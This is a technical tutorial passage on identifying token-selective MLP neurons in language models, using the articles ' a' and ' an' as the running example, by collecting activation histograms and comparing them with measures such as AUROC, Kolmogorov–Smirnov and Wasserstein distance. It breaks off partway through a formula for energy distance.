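# Finding token-selective neurons in language models by comparing activation distributions

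## What a token-selective neuron is

A token-selective neuron is a unit in a language model whose values on one or a few tokens differ clearly from its values on other tokens. Interpretability researchers look for such units because a neuron is among the smallest parts of a model that might have a plain, easily tested description, such as "high on the word *weather*, near zero elsewhere". One way to find them is to choose two tokens, record each neuron's values on both, measure the distance between the two sets of values, and rank the neurons by that distance.

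### Tokens, the residual stream and the MLP layer

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments and punctuation marks. A space usually belongs to the token that follows it, so " an" with a leading space is the English article, while "an" without one is mostly a fragment of a longer word. The model treats the two as unrelated vocabulary entries.

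The model looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. No block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so that, in the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector after layer $i$ is

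$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the stream with one vector per vocabulary entry (the unembedding), and the resulting scores, the logits, give the probabilities of the next token. A vector that starts out standing for the current token therefore ends up as a prediction of the one after it, which is the source of most of the ambiguity in the word "selective".

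MLP blocks come in two common designs. Write $x$ for the normalised residual stream at one position and ignore bias terms. The plain design, which the Pythia models use with the GELU nonlinearity, computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{up}}\,x).$$

The gated design, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 use with the SiLU nonlinearity (also known as Swish), computes

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

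where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Here $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, with $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. Both are smooth versions of the older ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, and both let small negative values through where ReLU gives exactly zero.

A neuron is one hidden unit of this block. In the gated design, neuron $j$ has a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$, a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and a column of $W_{\text{down}}$, and what it adds to the residual stream is

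$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},j}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},j}\cdot x)\;w_{\text{down},j}.$$

That is two numbers multiplied together, times a fixed output vector. "The neuron's activation" could thus refer to several quantities:

| Where one takes the value | Plain GELU layer | Gated SiLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the nonlinearity | pre-activation, $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ | pre-activation, $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ |
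| After the nonlinearity | activation, $\mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)$ | gate activation, $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)$ |
| The second input | none | up projection, $w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$ |
| The number that multiplies the output weights | activation, as above | gate-up product |

The names can be confusing. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* that the "up" projection feeds the nonlinearity in the plain design but bypasses it in the gated design.

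The choice among these quantities can change the answer. Suppose a gated neuron has a pre-activation of 2 on two different tokens, so its gate activation is about 1.76 on both. If the up projection is 3 on one token and −3 on the other, the products are about 5.3 and −5.3, so the neuron adds its output vector in one case and subtracts it in the other. Recording only the gate activation would miss this difference. The sign of the product means little by itself, because flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

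### Three meanings of "selective for a token"

The running example is the English indefinite article, " a" versus " an". The two tokens have the same meaning and nearly the same grammar, but differ in what can follow them. The choice depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, as in *a university* and *an hour*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in small Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models. These models' tokenizers have a single token for each form, so the comparison is between two tokens.

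Calling a neuron selective for " an" may mean that it responds when " an" is the current input. In *She ate an apple*, this refers to the neuron's value at the position of " an". Distinguishing " an" from " a" at that position is easy, since their embeddings already differ before the first layer.

They may instead mean that the neuron responds when " an" is about to come next. The relevant position is then " ate", one step earlier, where the input contains no article and the model has to use other information to choose between *a* and *an*. To find that information, Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on word embeddings to tell words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. They trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree (*apple*, *banana*) and tested it on exceptions (*hour*, *university*). It got 41 of 41 right in the Llama model, 39 of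 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. They then invented tokens that differed only along the classifier's direction and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing one of them into English. Moving the invented token along that direction shifted the models' preference from *a* to *an*. Kim and Lee propose that, at the position before the article, the model predicts the coming noun and picks the article to suit its sound.

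This complicates the search for a neuron. One that separates the positions before " a" from the positions before " an" may have nothing to do with articles as such. It may respond to an expected vowel sound, or to one particular expected noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found internal features of the noun-specific sort in the Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model has active features for *accountant*, and these push it towards " an". (The features are units of transcoders, separately trained stand-ins for the MLP blocks, and not neurons.)

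"About to come next" also has two meanings, because the next token in the text can differ from the one the model predicts. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted " a", even where " an" was right. Of the five models whose features they traced, only the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80 percent of the " an" cases right. A researcher who sorts positions by the true next token in a small model is therefore often sorting by a token the model did not predict.

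The remaining meaning concerns effect. The neuron may raise the output score of " an", whatever it responds to. Leaving aside the final normalisation, its direct contribution to the gap between the two logits is

$$h_j\; w_{\text{down},j}\cdot(u_{\text{an}} - u_{\text{a}}),$$

where $h_j$ is the number that multiplies the output weights and $u_{\text{an}}$ and $u_{\text{a}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. A neuron can also act on the score indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Hanna and Ameisen could tell the two routes apart for their *accountant* features. When they boosted those features but froze all the others, most of the benefit for " an" disappeared, so much of the effect must have gone through other features on the way.

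These properties sometimes coincide, but they don't have to. *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a 2023 post by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that is active before " an" and also raises that token's score. Recorded activations can show how a neuron responds to the current token or ahead of the next one, depending on the position at which one records them. One needs the output weights or an experiment to determine the neuron's effect on the score.

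### Distributions, ablation and polysemantic neurons

An activation distribution is the spread of values a neuron takes over many occurrences of a given token. The context differs between occurrences, so the values vary, often by a lot. In the running example, each neuron has one distribution for " a" and one for " an". It also has a separate pair for the positions just before the two articles, and mixing the two pairs would distort both.

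Selectivity is how far apart these distributions are. Most older definitions reduce each distribution to its mean. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) defines selectivity as the average activation over sentences that contain a concept minus the average over sentences that do not. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses an index for image networks that ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average activity on every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. As the paper acknowledges, this index is limited because a unit that carries some information about many classes scores low.

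Ablation is the standard way to test whether a neuron matters. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activation with a fixed value while the model runs and checks what gets worse. Zero is the simplest value, but if the activation is rarely near zero in ordinary use, the later layers receive inputs that did not occur in training, which may itself cause the damage. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly use the neuron's mean activation over a dataset, which removes the variation and keeps the typical level.

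A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated inputs. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ranked units in GPT-2 by how strongly they respond to positive and to negative film reviews. More than 60 percent of the units in the top 30 percent for one class were also in the top 30 percent for the other, so a unit can rank high for both. This is little evidence of how common polysemanticity is among MLP neurons, because the units are components of a layer's hidden state, not MLP neurons, and the two kinds of review are related. Researchers still disagree about whether single neurons are a sensible unit of study, though Arora and colleagues found them about as sparse a basis as the learned features many prefer.

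### Why a list of top activations is not enough

Researchers usually begin studying a neuron by listing the texts on which its activation is highest. Even if all twenty texts on the list have " an" as the next word, the list alone is not enough to show that the neuron is selective for " an".

The list shows what share of the neuron's strongest activations occur on " an", but selectivity depends on the neuron's values across all occurrences of " an", most of which activate it far too weakly to appear on the list. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest example, from the image classifier AlexNet. Of the 60 images that most strongly activated one of its units, 59 showed monarch butterflies, which made the unit a butterfly detector by a criterion then in use. But of the 1,241 monarch butterfly images in the dataset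 that the network classified correctly, only those 59, about 5 percent, reached the level of the top 60. Another 72 produced an activation of exactly zero, and the rest were spread in between.

A neuron can separate two classes well and still be a poor detector of either, as the same unit shows. At the best threshold Gale and colleagues could find, the share of butterfly images that activated the unit above the threshold was 82 percentage points higher than the share of other images that did. Yet more than 99 percent of the images above the threshold were not butterflies, because butterflies made up so little of the set of over 700,000 images. Comparing " a" with " an" tests for separation, which is a weaker property than being a good detector.

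Token frequency also distorts the lists. Suppose " a" is eight times as common as " an" in a corpus, and a neuron has the same distribution of activations on both. About 18 of every 20 top activations on the two articles will then fall on " a", so the neuron will look selective for " a" even though it responds to both in the same way.

The choice of corpus matters for a related reason. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the top sentences for one unit in the final layer of the BERT model. In a set of questions from the website Quora they were about the meaning of songs; in sentences from Wikipedia they opened with dates; in novels, people were taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The annotators agreed on some pattern in 20 of 25 lists for single units, which sounds encouraging until one sees that they also did so in 27 of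 33 lists for random directions in the same space. (These were units of a sentence embedding, not MLP neurons, but the lists work the same way.)

A list can also make a description look right when it is far too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a unit that is active on pets and is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both fit the active pictures perfectly, and only the inactive pictures could show that "animal" is wrong. For the article neuron, the missing evidence is the positions before " a" and " the".

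Looking only at large positive activations can also mislead when neurons are gated. Kong and colleagues trace this habit to ReLU networks, where negative inputs produce an output of zero. In *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a gated neuron's activations by the signs of its two inputs, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights match the token "again". They found no pattern in its largest positive activations. The activations that did fit, on tokens such as "once" where "again" is a likely next word, occurred when both inputs were negative. Both inputs were negative 17 percent of the time, and the activations in those cases were at most 1.58, in a neuron whose activations range from −5.12 to 3.48, so an ordinary list of top activations would have missed them.

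### Where the idea comes from

Researchers had long observed units that respond to particular words, but *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) drew attention to token detectors in large language models. The study covered Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active, and the study needed only that distinction. Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of text and looked for neurons with at least 95 percent of their activations on just one to five tokens. Among those tokens, they kept the ones on which the neuron was active at least 95 percent of the time. They accepted the neuron if the remaining tokens still accounted for 95 percent of its activations. The butterfly unit would fail this test, which requires a neuron to be active almost only on its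 tokens and on almost every occurrence of them.

In the largest model, the search covered the first half of the layers and found 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital or a leading space. For over 80 percent of the detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that activate them. The "weather" neuron, for example, promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather". Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word to make room for the next one. If the same held for " an", a neuron selective for " an" as input would lower its score as output.

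Their criterion does not work for newer models. A GELU or SiLU neuron is almost never exactly zero, so "active" has to be defined by a threshold. The main reason to compare whole distributions is that any threshold discards most of the information in the activation values.

No canonical paper finds token-selective neurons by comparing activation distributions for a pair of tokens. The procedure combines methods from related work, nearly all of them tested on something other than token pairs. *TopK Language Models* (2025) is the closest in wording because it calls neurons "token-selective". It averages a neuron's activation on every token in the vocabulary and measures how concentrated the averages are. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses the "probeless" method, which ranks neurons by the difference between their mean activation on one concept and on all the others.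 *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores a neuron by how well its pre-activation ranks sentences with a concept above sentences without it. Kong and colleagues study Wasserstein neurons, whose values over ordinary text are far from a bell curve, so they measure distance between distributions without choosing any tokens.

The most closely related methods look for neurons specific to particular languages. LAPE, which *Language Arithmetics* (2025) builds on, counts how often each neuron is active in each language and picks those whose activity is concentrated in one or two. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) separates neurons that belong to a single language from those that two or three languages share. It puts 93.3 percent of the neurons it associates with Chinese in the shared group, most of them in a cluster with Japanese.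 Methods that look for one language at a time miss these shared neurons. The pairwise method compares the tokens " a" and " an" instead of languages. But two languages differ in thousands of words, so success at finding language neurons is only indirect evidence that a similar search will find neurons for two articles.

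## Collecting activations for two tokens

The comparison needs two sets of activation values for every neuron, one for each token. Collecting them involves choosing the two tokens and which spellings to include, picking a corpus, deciding whether to record at the token or one position before it, running the model, and storing a histogram for each neuron and token. These steps aren't technically hard, but two tokens rarely occur in the same contexts, so a neuron's activations can differ between them even if it responds only to the context.

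### The pair and its spellings

Both words in the pair should be common, and each should be a single token in the model under study. Whether a word is a single token depends on the tokenizer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that English text averages 3.94 characters per token with Llama 3's 128,000-entry vocabulary and 3.17 with Llama 2's tokenizer, so Llama 2 splits some words that Llama 3 keeps whole. If a word is split, one can record activations at its last piece, the first position where the model has processed the whole word. But that piece may also appear in other words, so it is usually easier to pick another pair.

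The article " a" also appears as " A", "A" and "a". It is safer to keep a separate histogram for each form, because the forms occur in different places. Capitalised articles come mostly at the start of a sentence, and a bare "a" may be a list label or part of a longer word. Neurons do often respond to several forms of a word as a group. In the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, Voita and colleagues found one detector for eight forms of *he*, including " him" and " Himself", and another for seven forms of *school*, including the fragment "chool". Separate histograms can easily be added together later to study such groups, but a pooled histogram cannot be split back into forms.

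### Corpus and position

Studying one token takes more text than studying a language, because a language study can use every token in its corpus. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* needed only 100,000 Wikipedia tokens per language. If " an" makes up one token in 400, that much text contains about 250 occurrences of it, and collecting 10,000 takes 4 million tokens. The text should also come from several kinds of source, because the quirks of a single source would affect both distributions. Voita and colleagues combined Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and code.

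The activations also depend on how the documents are fed in. Llama 3's developers packed several documents into one training sequence but used an attention mask to stop tokens in one document from attending to the others. Without such a mask, an article on cricket can affect the activations in the recipe that follows it. Running one document at a time avoids the problem.

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $h_j(t)$ for neuron $j$'s value there. For a token $w$, the two possible collections are

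$$C_j(w) = \{h_j(t) : x_t = w\}, \qquad N_j(w) = \{h_j(t) : x_{t+1} = w\}.$$

$C_j$ holds the values at positions where $w$ is the current token, and $N_j$ holds the values one position earlier. A single run of the model provides both. Small models often predict the wrong article, so the model's top prediction at each position in $N_j$ is worth saving to allow sorting by prediction instead of by text.

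### Storing a histogram for each neuron

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. At two bytes per value, one occurrence of one token takes up about 0.92 MB. That soon adds up:

| What one stores | For one token | For " a" and " an" |
|---|---|---|
| Every value, 100,000 occurrences | 92 GB | 184 GB |
| Histogram with 400 bins, four-byte counts | 734 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Histogram with 50 bins, four-byte counts | 92 MB | 184 MB |

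A histogram's size does not grow with the number of occurrences, although below 800 occurrences the raw values take less space than a 400-bin histogram. With 400 bins, recording both $C_j$ and $N_j$ at two places inside the neuron takes about 6 GB in total for the two articles, which fits on a laptop. For the whole vocabulary, even one collection at one place would take about 94 terabytes.

A neuron's histograms for the two tokens need the same bins to be comparable. The language-neuron study gave each neuron 400 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of its mean activation, with the mean and standard deviation pooled over all seven languages. Doing this for two tokens takes two passes over the text, one to find each neuron's range and one to fill the bins. An extra bin at each end holds values outside the range.

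That many bins are probably unnecessary. When the same study varied the number from 50 to 800, the set of single-language neurons it selected hardly changed. The overlap with the 400-bin selection (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either) was at least 0.996, and even with 10 bins it was 0.919. But the study used distributions over whole languages, which are broad. A neuron in an early layer might have a narrow peak for each of two tokens, and a coarse bin could contain both peaks. Starting with many bins has little downside, since neighbouring bins can be merged afterwards without error.

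A histogram doesn't record the context of each value, so it can't show which sentences produced the high values or whether two neurons were high on the same occurrences. It makes sense to also keep the raw values for a few thousand occurrences, with a note of where each came from.

### How context can imitate selectivity

The word " whilst" is a near-synonym of " while" but is largely British and Commonwealth, so the text around it tends to contain *colour* and *Labour*, whereas the text around " while" more often contains *color* and *labor*. A neuron that tracks the variety of English will have different activation distributions on the two words, even if it would have the same activation on either word in the same sentence.

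Such neurons exist. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found them in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, mostly by working from the model's weights. Six of the layer's attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text and depend only weakly on what it says. Their combined effect on neuron $j$'s pre-activation is therefore close to a weighted sum over the tokens so far,

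$$\sum_i p_i\, c_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is how much the token there pushes the neuron up or down. Gibson fixed the current token as " the", fixed its position at the middle of the context window, and computed $c_j$ for every entry in the vocabulary. A neuron counted as context-sensitive if its twentieth-largest contribution, ignoring sign, passed a threshold.

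The tokens that push neuron 704 up most include "UK", "favour", "BBC", "centre" and "whilst", while "favor", "color", "mom" and "gotten" are among those that push it down. It is active on Commonwealth English and not on American English. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religious writing or computer code. The formula is an approximation, but on 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between its estimate and the true contribution of the six heads was about 0.95 across the context-sensitive neurons. Because the current token was always " the", it can't account for any of the variation.

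A token comparison requires the opposite, a fixed context and a varied token. This also suggests a simple check. If a neuron separates " whilst" from " while", one can compare its values on " the" in the same two sets of documents. If those differ by about as much, the neuron is probably responding to the document. Gibson's neurons are in the first layer of a small model, but later layers receive more information about context, so there is no reason to expect the problem to go away there.

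Position can mislead in the same way. In letters, " Dear" comes near the beginning and " Sincerely" near the end, so a neuron that depends only on position would separate them perfectly. Voita and colleagues looked for positional neurons by measuring the mutual information between position and whether the neuron is active:

$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p \log\frac{f_p}{f} + (1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

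Here $f_p$ is the share of texts in which the neuron is active at position $p$, $f$ is its overall share, and $T$ was 2,048. A neuron whose activity doesn't depend on position scores zero, and one that is always active in the first half of the text and never in the second scores 0.69 with natural logarithms. The study's cut-off of 0.05 also catches much weaker patterns. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together covered every position. Larger models relied less on such neurons, so position may be a smaller worry in an 8-billion-parameter model than topic or dialect, though it is easy enough to control for both.

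### Matching the contexts

To study how a neuron responds to the current token, one can match the contexts of the two tokens exactly. In these models, a neuron's value depends only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. So one can take the beginning of a sentence, such as *She ate*, add " a" in one run and " an" in another, and record the neuron's value at the article. Topic, dialect and position are then identical, and any difference in the neuron's value comes from the token. Both versions are grammatical so far, because the noun has not appeared yet.

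The two tokens can still differ in how much the model expected them. After *He waited for half*, the word " an" is likely and " a" is odd. If all the beginnings came from sentences that originally had " an", a neuron that responds to surprising tokens would look selective for " a". Taking half the beginnings from sentences with " a" and half from sentences with " an", and running each with both articles, balances these expectations. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the neuron separates the articles in both or only in one.

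Swapping the token doesn't work when studying the next token. At " ate", the model has not yet seen the article, so changing it leaves every activation the same. A neuron can only distinguish the position before " a" from the position before " an" if the earlier text differs, and then the contexts are no longer fully matched. They can still be partly matched by using the same preceding word, similar topics and the same source. The expected nouns should be as varied as possible, so that a neuron for *accountant* isn't mistaken for a neuron for " an". Even so, a difference found this way is weaker evidence about the token than a difference found by swapping it.

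In ordinary text, where one can't construct the contexts, position is the easiest property to match. One divides the positions into ranges and draws the same number of occurrences of each token from each range. One can match document types the same way.

### Dropping the first position

The first position in a sequence should be left out. Language models produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a handful of the residual stream's coordinates, at a few tokens, usually the first. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced them mainly to MLP blocks. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the second layer's MLP and persist until an MLP near the end cancels them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found one layer at which the difference between the first token and the rest peaks in all three of the MLP's projections at once, and reports that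 the affected token ends up hundreds or even thousands of times larger than the others.

These large values are also uninformative. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors at these positions are nearly constant after normalisation, so the later MLPs receive almost the same input there whatever the text. If " An" opens a document, the values collected there would have little to do with the token itself.

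These extreme values can also make the histogram too coarse. Suppose a neuron's values normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but one position in 500 gives a value of 1,000. The overall standard deviation rises to about 45. If 400 bins cover three standard deviations on either side of the mean, nearly all the ordinary values fall into about nine of them. Many models put a special start token in the first position, so neither token in the pair appears there. Voita and colleagues excluded the start token from their counts because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons.

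### Minimal pairs

Minimal pairs from linguistics are ready-made matched contexts. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one acceptable and the other not, such as *The cats sleep* and *The cats sleeps*. The standard English collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 pairs each. COMPS is a similar collection whose pairs differ in meaning, and *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2025) added Chinese and German versions.

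The published work closest to the token comparison is *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025). It recorded every neuron in a Qwen3 model at the last token of each sentence, then scored how reliably each neuron distinguished the acceptable sentence in a pair from the unacceptable one. This separability score is based on correlation and doesn't use a classifier. The average score per layer peaked in early layers for syntax and word forms, and in middle to late layers for conceptual understanding. The neurons most sensitive to these contrasts formed clusters, some tied to one domain and some general.

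The study, however, tests sentences, not tokens. Recording at the last token is sensible because the model has not seen the whole sentence before then. But if both sentences end in the same full stop, the neuron's current token is the same and only the context differs. The result supports scoring single neurons on paired data, but it is not evidence that the method finds neurons for particular tokens.

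Pairing also changes what counts as a difference. Suppose a neuron has values of 1.0, 3.0 and 5.0 on " a" in three contexts, and 1.2, 3.2 and 5.2 on " an" in the same three. The value is 0.2 higher on " an" in every context, and a score that uses the pairs can detect this. But the two distributions overlap almost entirely, so the neuron is not token-selective by the definition used here. A histogram would not show the effect, which is another reason to keep some raw values.

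The two sentences in a pair share a topic and most of their words, and BLiMP's templates also aim to control sentence length and word frequency. However, the sentences are less natural than ordinary prose. Half of them contain an error by design, so a neuron may be responding to the error, or to the surprise it causes, rather than to the grammatical feature being studied. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that the templates often produce sentences with little variety in structure and implausible meanings. A neuron that separates the paired sentences might behave differently in ordinary prose.

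Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested whether the templates were responsible. They studied seven models and, in the main experiments, used residual stream units instead of MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they used a t-test to compare the absolute values of last-token activations between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and kept the top 1 percent of units. The units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon. When they used only the grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03 percent, about what would be expected by chance.

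That rules out units that top the list merely because their values are large or erratic. It is weaker evidence that the templates aren't responsible. If a template makes a particular word more common in the ungrammatical sentences, a unit that responds to that word will show up in both halves of the real data, and random labels will remove this effect as they would any other. Their comparison with sentence sets built in different ways is better evidence, because the units also overlapped significantly there for two kinds of phenomenon. Using absolute values has another drawback, since a unit at 2 on one sentence and −2 on the other shows no difference.

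### Where in the neuron to record

In a gated model, one must still choose between recording the pre-activation, the gate activation and the gate-up product. The pre-activation keeps some distinctions that the nonlinearity removes. As its input becomes more negative, SiLU falls slightly below zero and then rises back towards it, so pre-activations of −0.5 and −2.5 both give about −0.19. Gate activations can be computed later from saved pre-activations. Reconstructing the product from either one also requires the up projection's output at the same position.

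Gate activations are positive less often than gate-up products. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that gate activations in Llama-3.1-8B were positive 24.7 percent of the time, ranging from 16 percent in one middle layer to 48 percent in the last. Gate-up products were positive 50.0 percent of the time, and every layer was within 0.2 percentage points of 50 percent. A smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, showed the same pattern.

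This matters for any method that calls a neuron "active" when its value is positive and counts how often that happens. Let $p$ be the chance that the gate activation is positive and $q$ the chance that the up projection is. If the two signs are independent, the product is positive with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q),$$

which is one half whenever $q$ is one half, whatever $p$ may be. So a neuron whose gate is positive on 90 percent of the occurrences of " an" and 10 percent of those of " a" can have a product that is positive half the time on both. The count shows nothing. The distributions can still be very different: on " an" the products may spread far out on both sides of zero, while on " a" they stay close to it.

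The 50 percent average does not prove that every neuron behaves like this. The sign of the product is arbitrary, so training has no obvious reason to prefer one, and an average over many thousands of neurons should be near one half even if individual neurons favor one sign. Counting still works for a neuron whose up projection is nearly always positive. A more telling result came when the study selected its language neurons from products instead of gate activations. Methods that count positive values lost 74 to 90 percent of their selectivity on Wikipedia text, while the method that compares distributions lost 29 to 37 percent.

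Even the distribution method did better with gate activations, perhaps partly because the languages' mean values are about four times closer together at the product. The product is still the better value to record for studying what the neuron adds to the residual stream, while the pre-activation better shows what the gate responds to. Storing both for two tokens takes a few gigabytes, and a neuron that separates " a" from " an" at only one of them is worth examining further.

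## Measuring the distance between two activation distributions

Two reasonable distance measures can rank the same neurons in opposite orders, mostly because some measures depend on the size of the activations while others depend only on how well the activations distinguish the two tokens. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, review ten distance measures, several of which suit single neurons.

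Write $P$ for a neuron's activation distribution on " a" and $Q$ for its distribution on " an", with densities $f$ and $g$. $X$ and $Y$ are random values from $P$ and $Q$. $F(x)$ is the share of values on " a" that are at or below $x$, and $G(x)$ is the same for " an". Three invented neurons will serve as test cases, where $N(m, s)$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

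| Neuron | Values on " a" | Values on " an" |
|---|---|---|
| A | $N(0,1)$ | $N(2,1)$ |
| B | $N(0,10)$ | $N(5,10)$ |
| C | $N(0,1)$ | half from $N(-3,1)$, half from $N(3,1)$ |

Neuron A's distributions on the two tokens barely overlap. Neuron B's means are further apart than Neuron A's, but its values vary so much that its two distributions mostly overlap. Neuron C has a mean of zero on both tokens, but its values are usually near zero on " a" and far from zero on " an". A gate-up product can behave this way if the gate opens on " an" and the up projection takes either sign.

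### Comparing typical values

The standardised mean difference divides the gap between the means by the typical spread on one token:

$$d = \frac{\mu_Q - \mu_P}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2\right)}.$$

Here $s$ is the within-token standard deviation. The measure is large when the means are far apart relative to the neuron's ordinary variation. It is 2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, because it measures only the difference between the means.

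A version of this score appears in Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, who used it to find neurons specific to mathematics or coding. They compared tasks, not tokens, and divided by the standard deviation over all prompts together. That standard deviation includes the gap between the groups, so the score has a ceiling. With two groups of equal size it becomes

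$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + d^2/4}},$$

which is always below 2. A neuron with $d = 2$ scores 1.41 and one with $d = 20$ scores 1.99. The order stays the same, but the best neurons end up so close together that sampling noise can easily reshuffle them.

Siam and colleagues also took absolute values of the gate-up products before averaging. This would make neuron C detectable, because its mean absolute value is 0.80 on " a" and 3.00 on " an". But it also makes neurons whose values differ only in sign undetectable.

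AUROC replaces the means with a comparison of individual values:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(Y > X) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(Y = X).$$

AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of " an" activations above a threshold against the share of " a" activations above it, as the threshold varies. Neuron A has an AUROC of 0.92, so a randomly chosen activation on " an" exceeds a randomly chosen activation on " a" 92 percent of the time. Neuron B has an AUROC of 0.64. An AUROC below 0.5 means the neuron's activation is usually lower on " an", so a ranking should use the distance from 0.5 in either direction.

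AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so a single very large activation can't dominate it as it can a mean. But neuron C scores exactly 0.5, the same as a neuron that doesn't distinguish the tokens. Half its values on " an" tend to be below those on " a" and half above, and these cancel.

### Comparing cumulative curves

Plotting $F$ and $G$ on the same axes gives two curves that rise from 0 to 1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

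$$\mathrm{KS} = \sup_x |F(x) - G(x)|.$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is large when one threshold separates the tokens well. For neuron A, the best threshold is 1, with 84 percent of the " a" values and 16 percent of the " an" values below it, a gap of 0.68. For neuron C, the best threshold is about 1.73, and the gap is only 0.41 because the " an" values lie far out on both sides and one threshold can cut off only one side.

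The Wasserstein-1 distance is the whole area between the curves. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, describe it as measuring "horizontal" discrepancies, since one can also compute it by comparing the values at each quantile:

$$W_1 = \int |G(x) - F(x)|\,dx = \int_0^1 |b(t) - a(t)|\,dt.$$

Here a share $t$ of the activations on " a" are at or below $a(t)$, and $b(t)$ is defined the same way for " an". The second form matches the lowest 1 percent of values on " a" with the lowest 1 percent on " an", and so on up, then averages the distances. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, the result is the size of the shift, which is 2 for neuron A and 5 for neuron B. Wasserstein-1 therefore scores B well above A, although an activation of A is far stronger evidence of which article is present. Neuron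 C gets 2.20, so the distance also detects a difference that leaves the mean unchanged.

Energy distance compares differences between tokens with differences within each token:

$$\mathrm{ED} = 2\,m_{PQ} - m_{PP} - m_{QQ},$$

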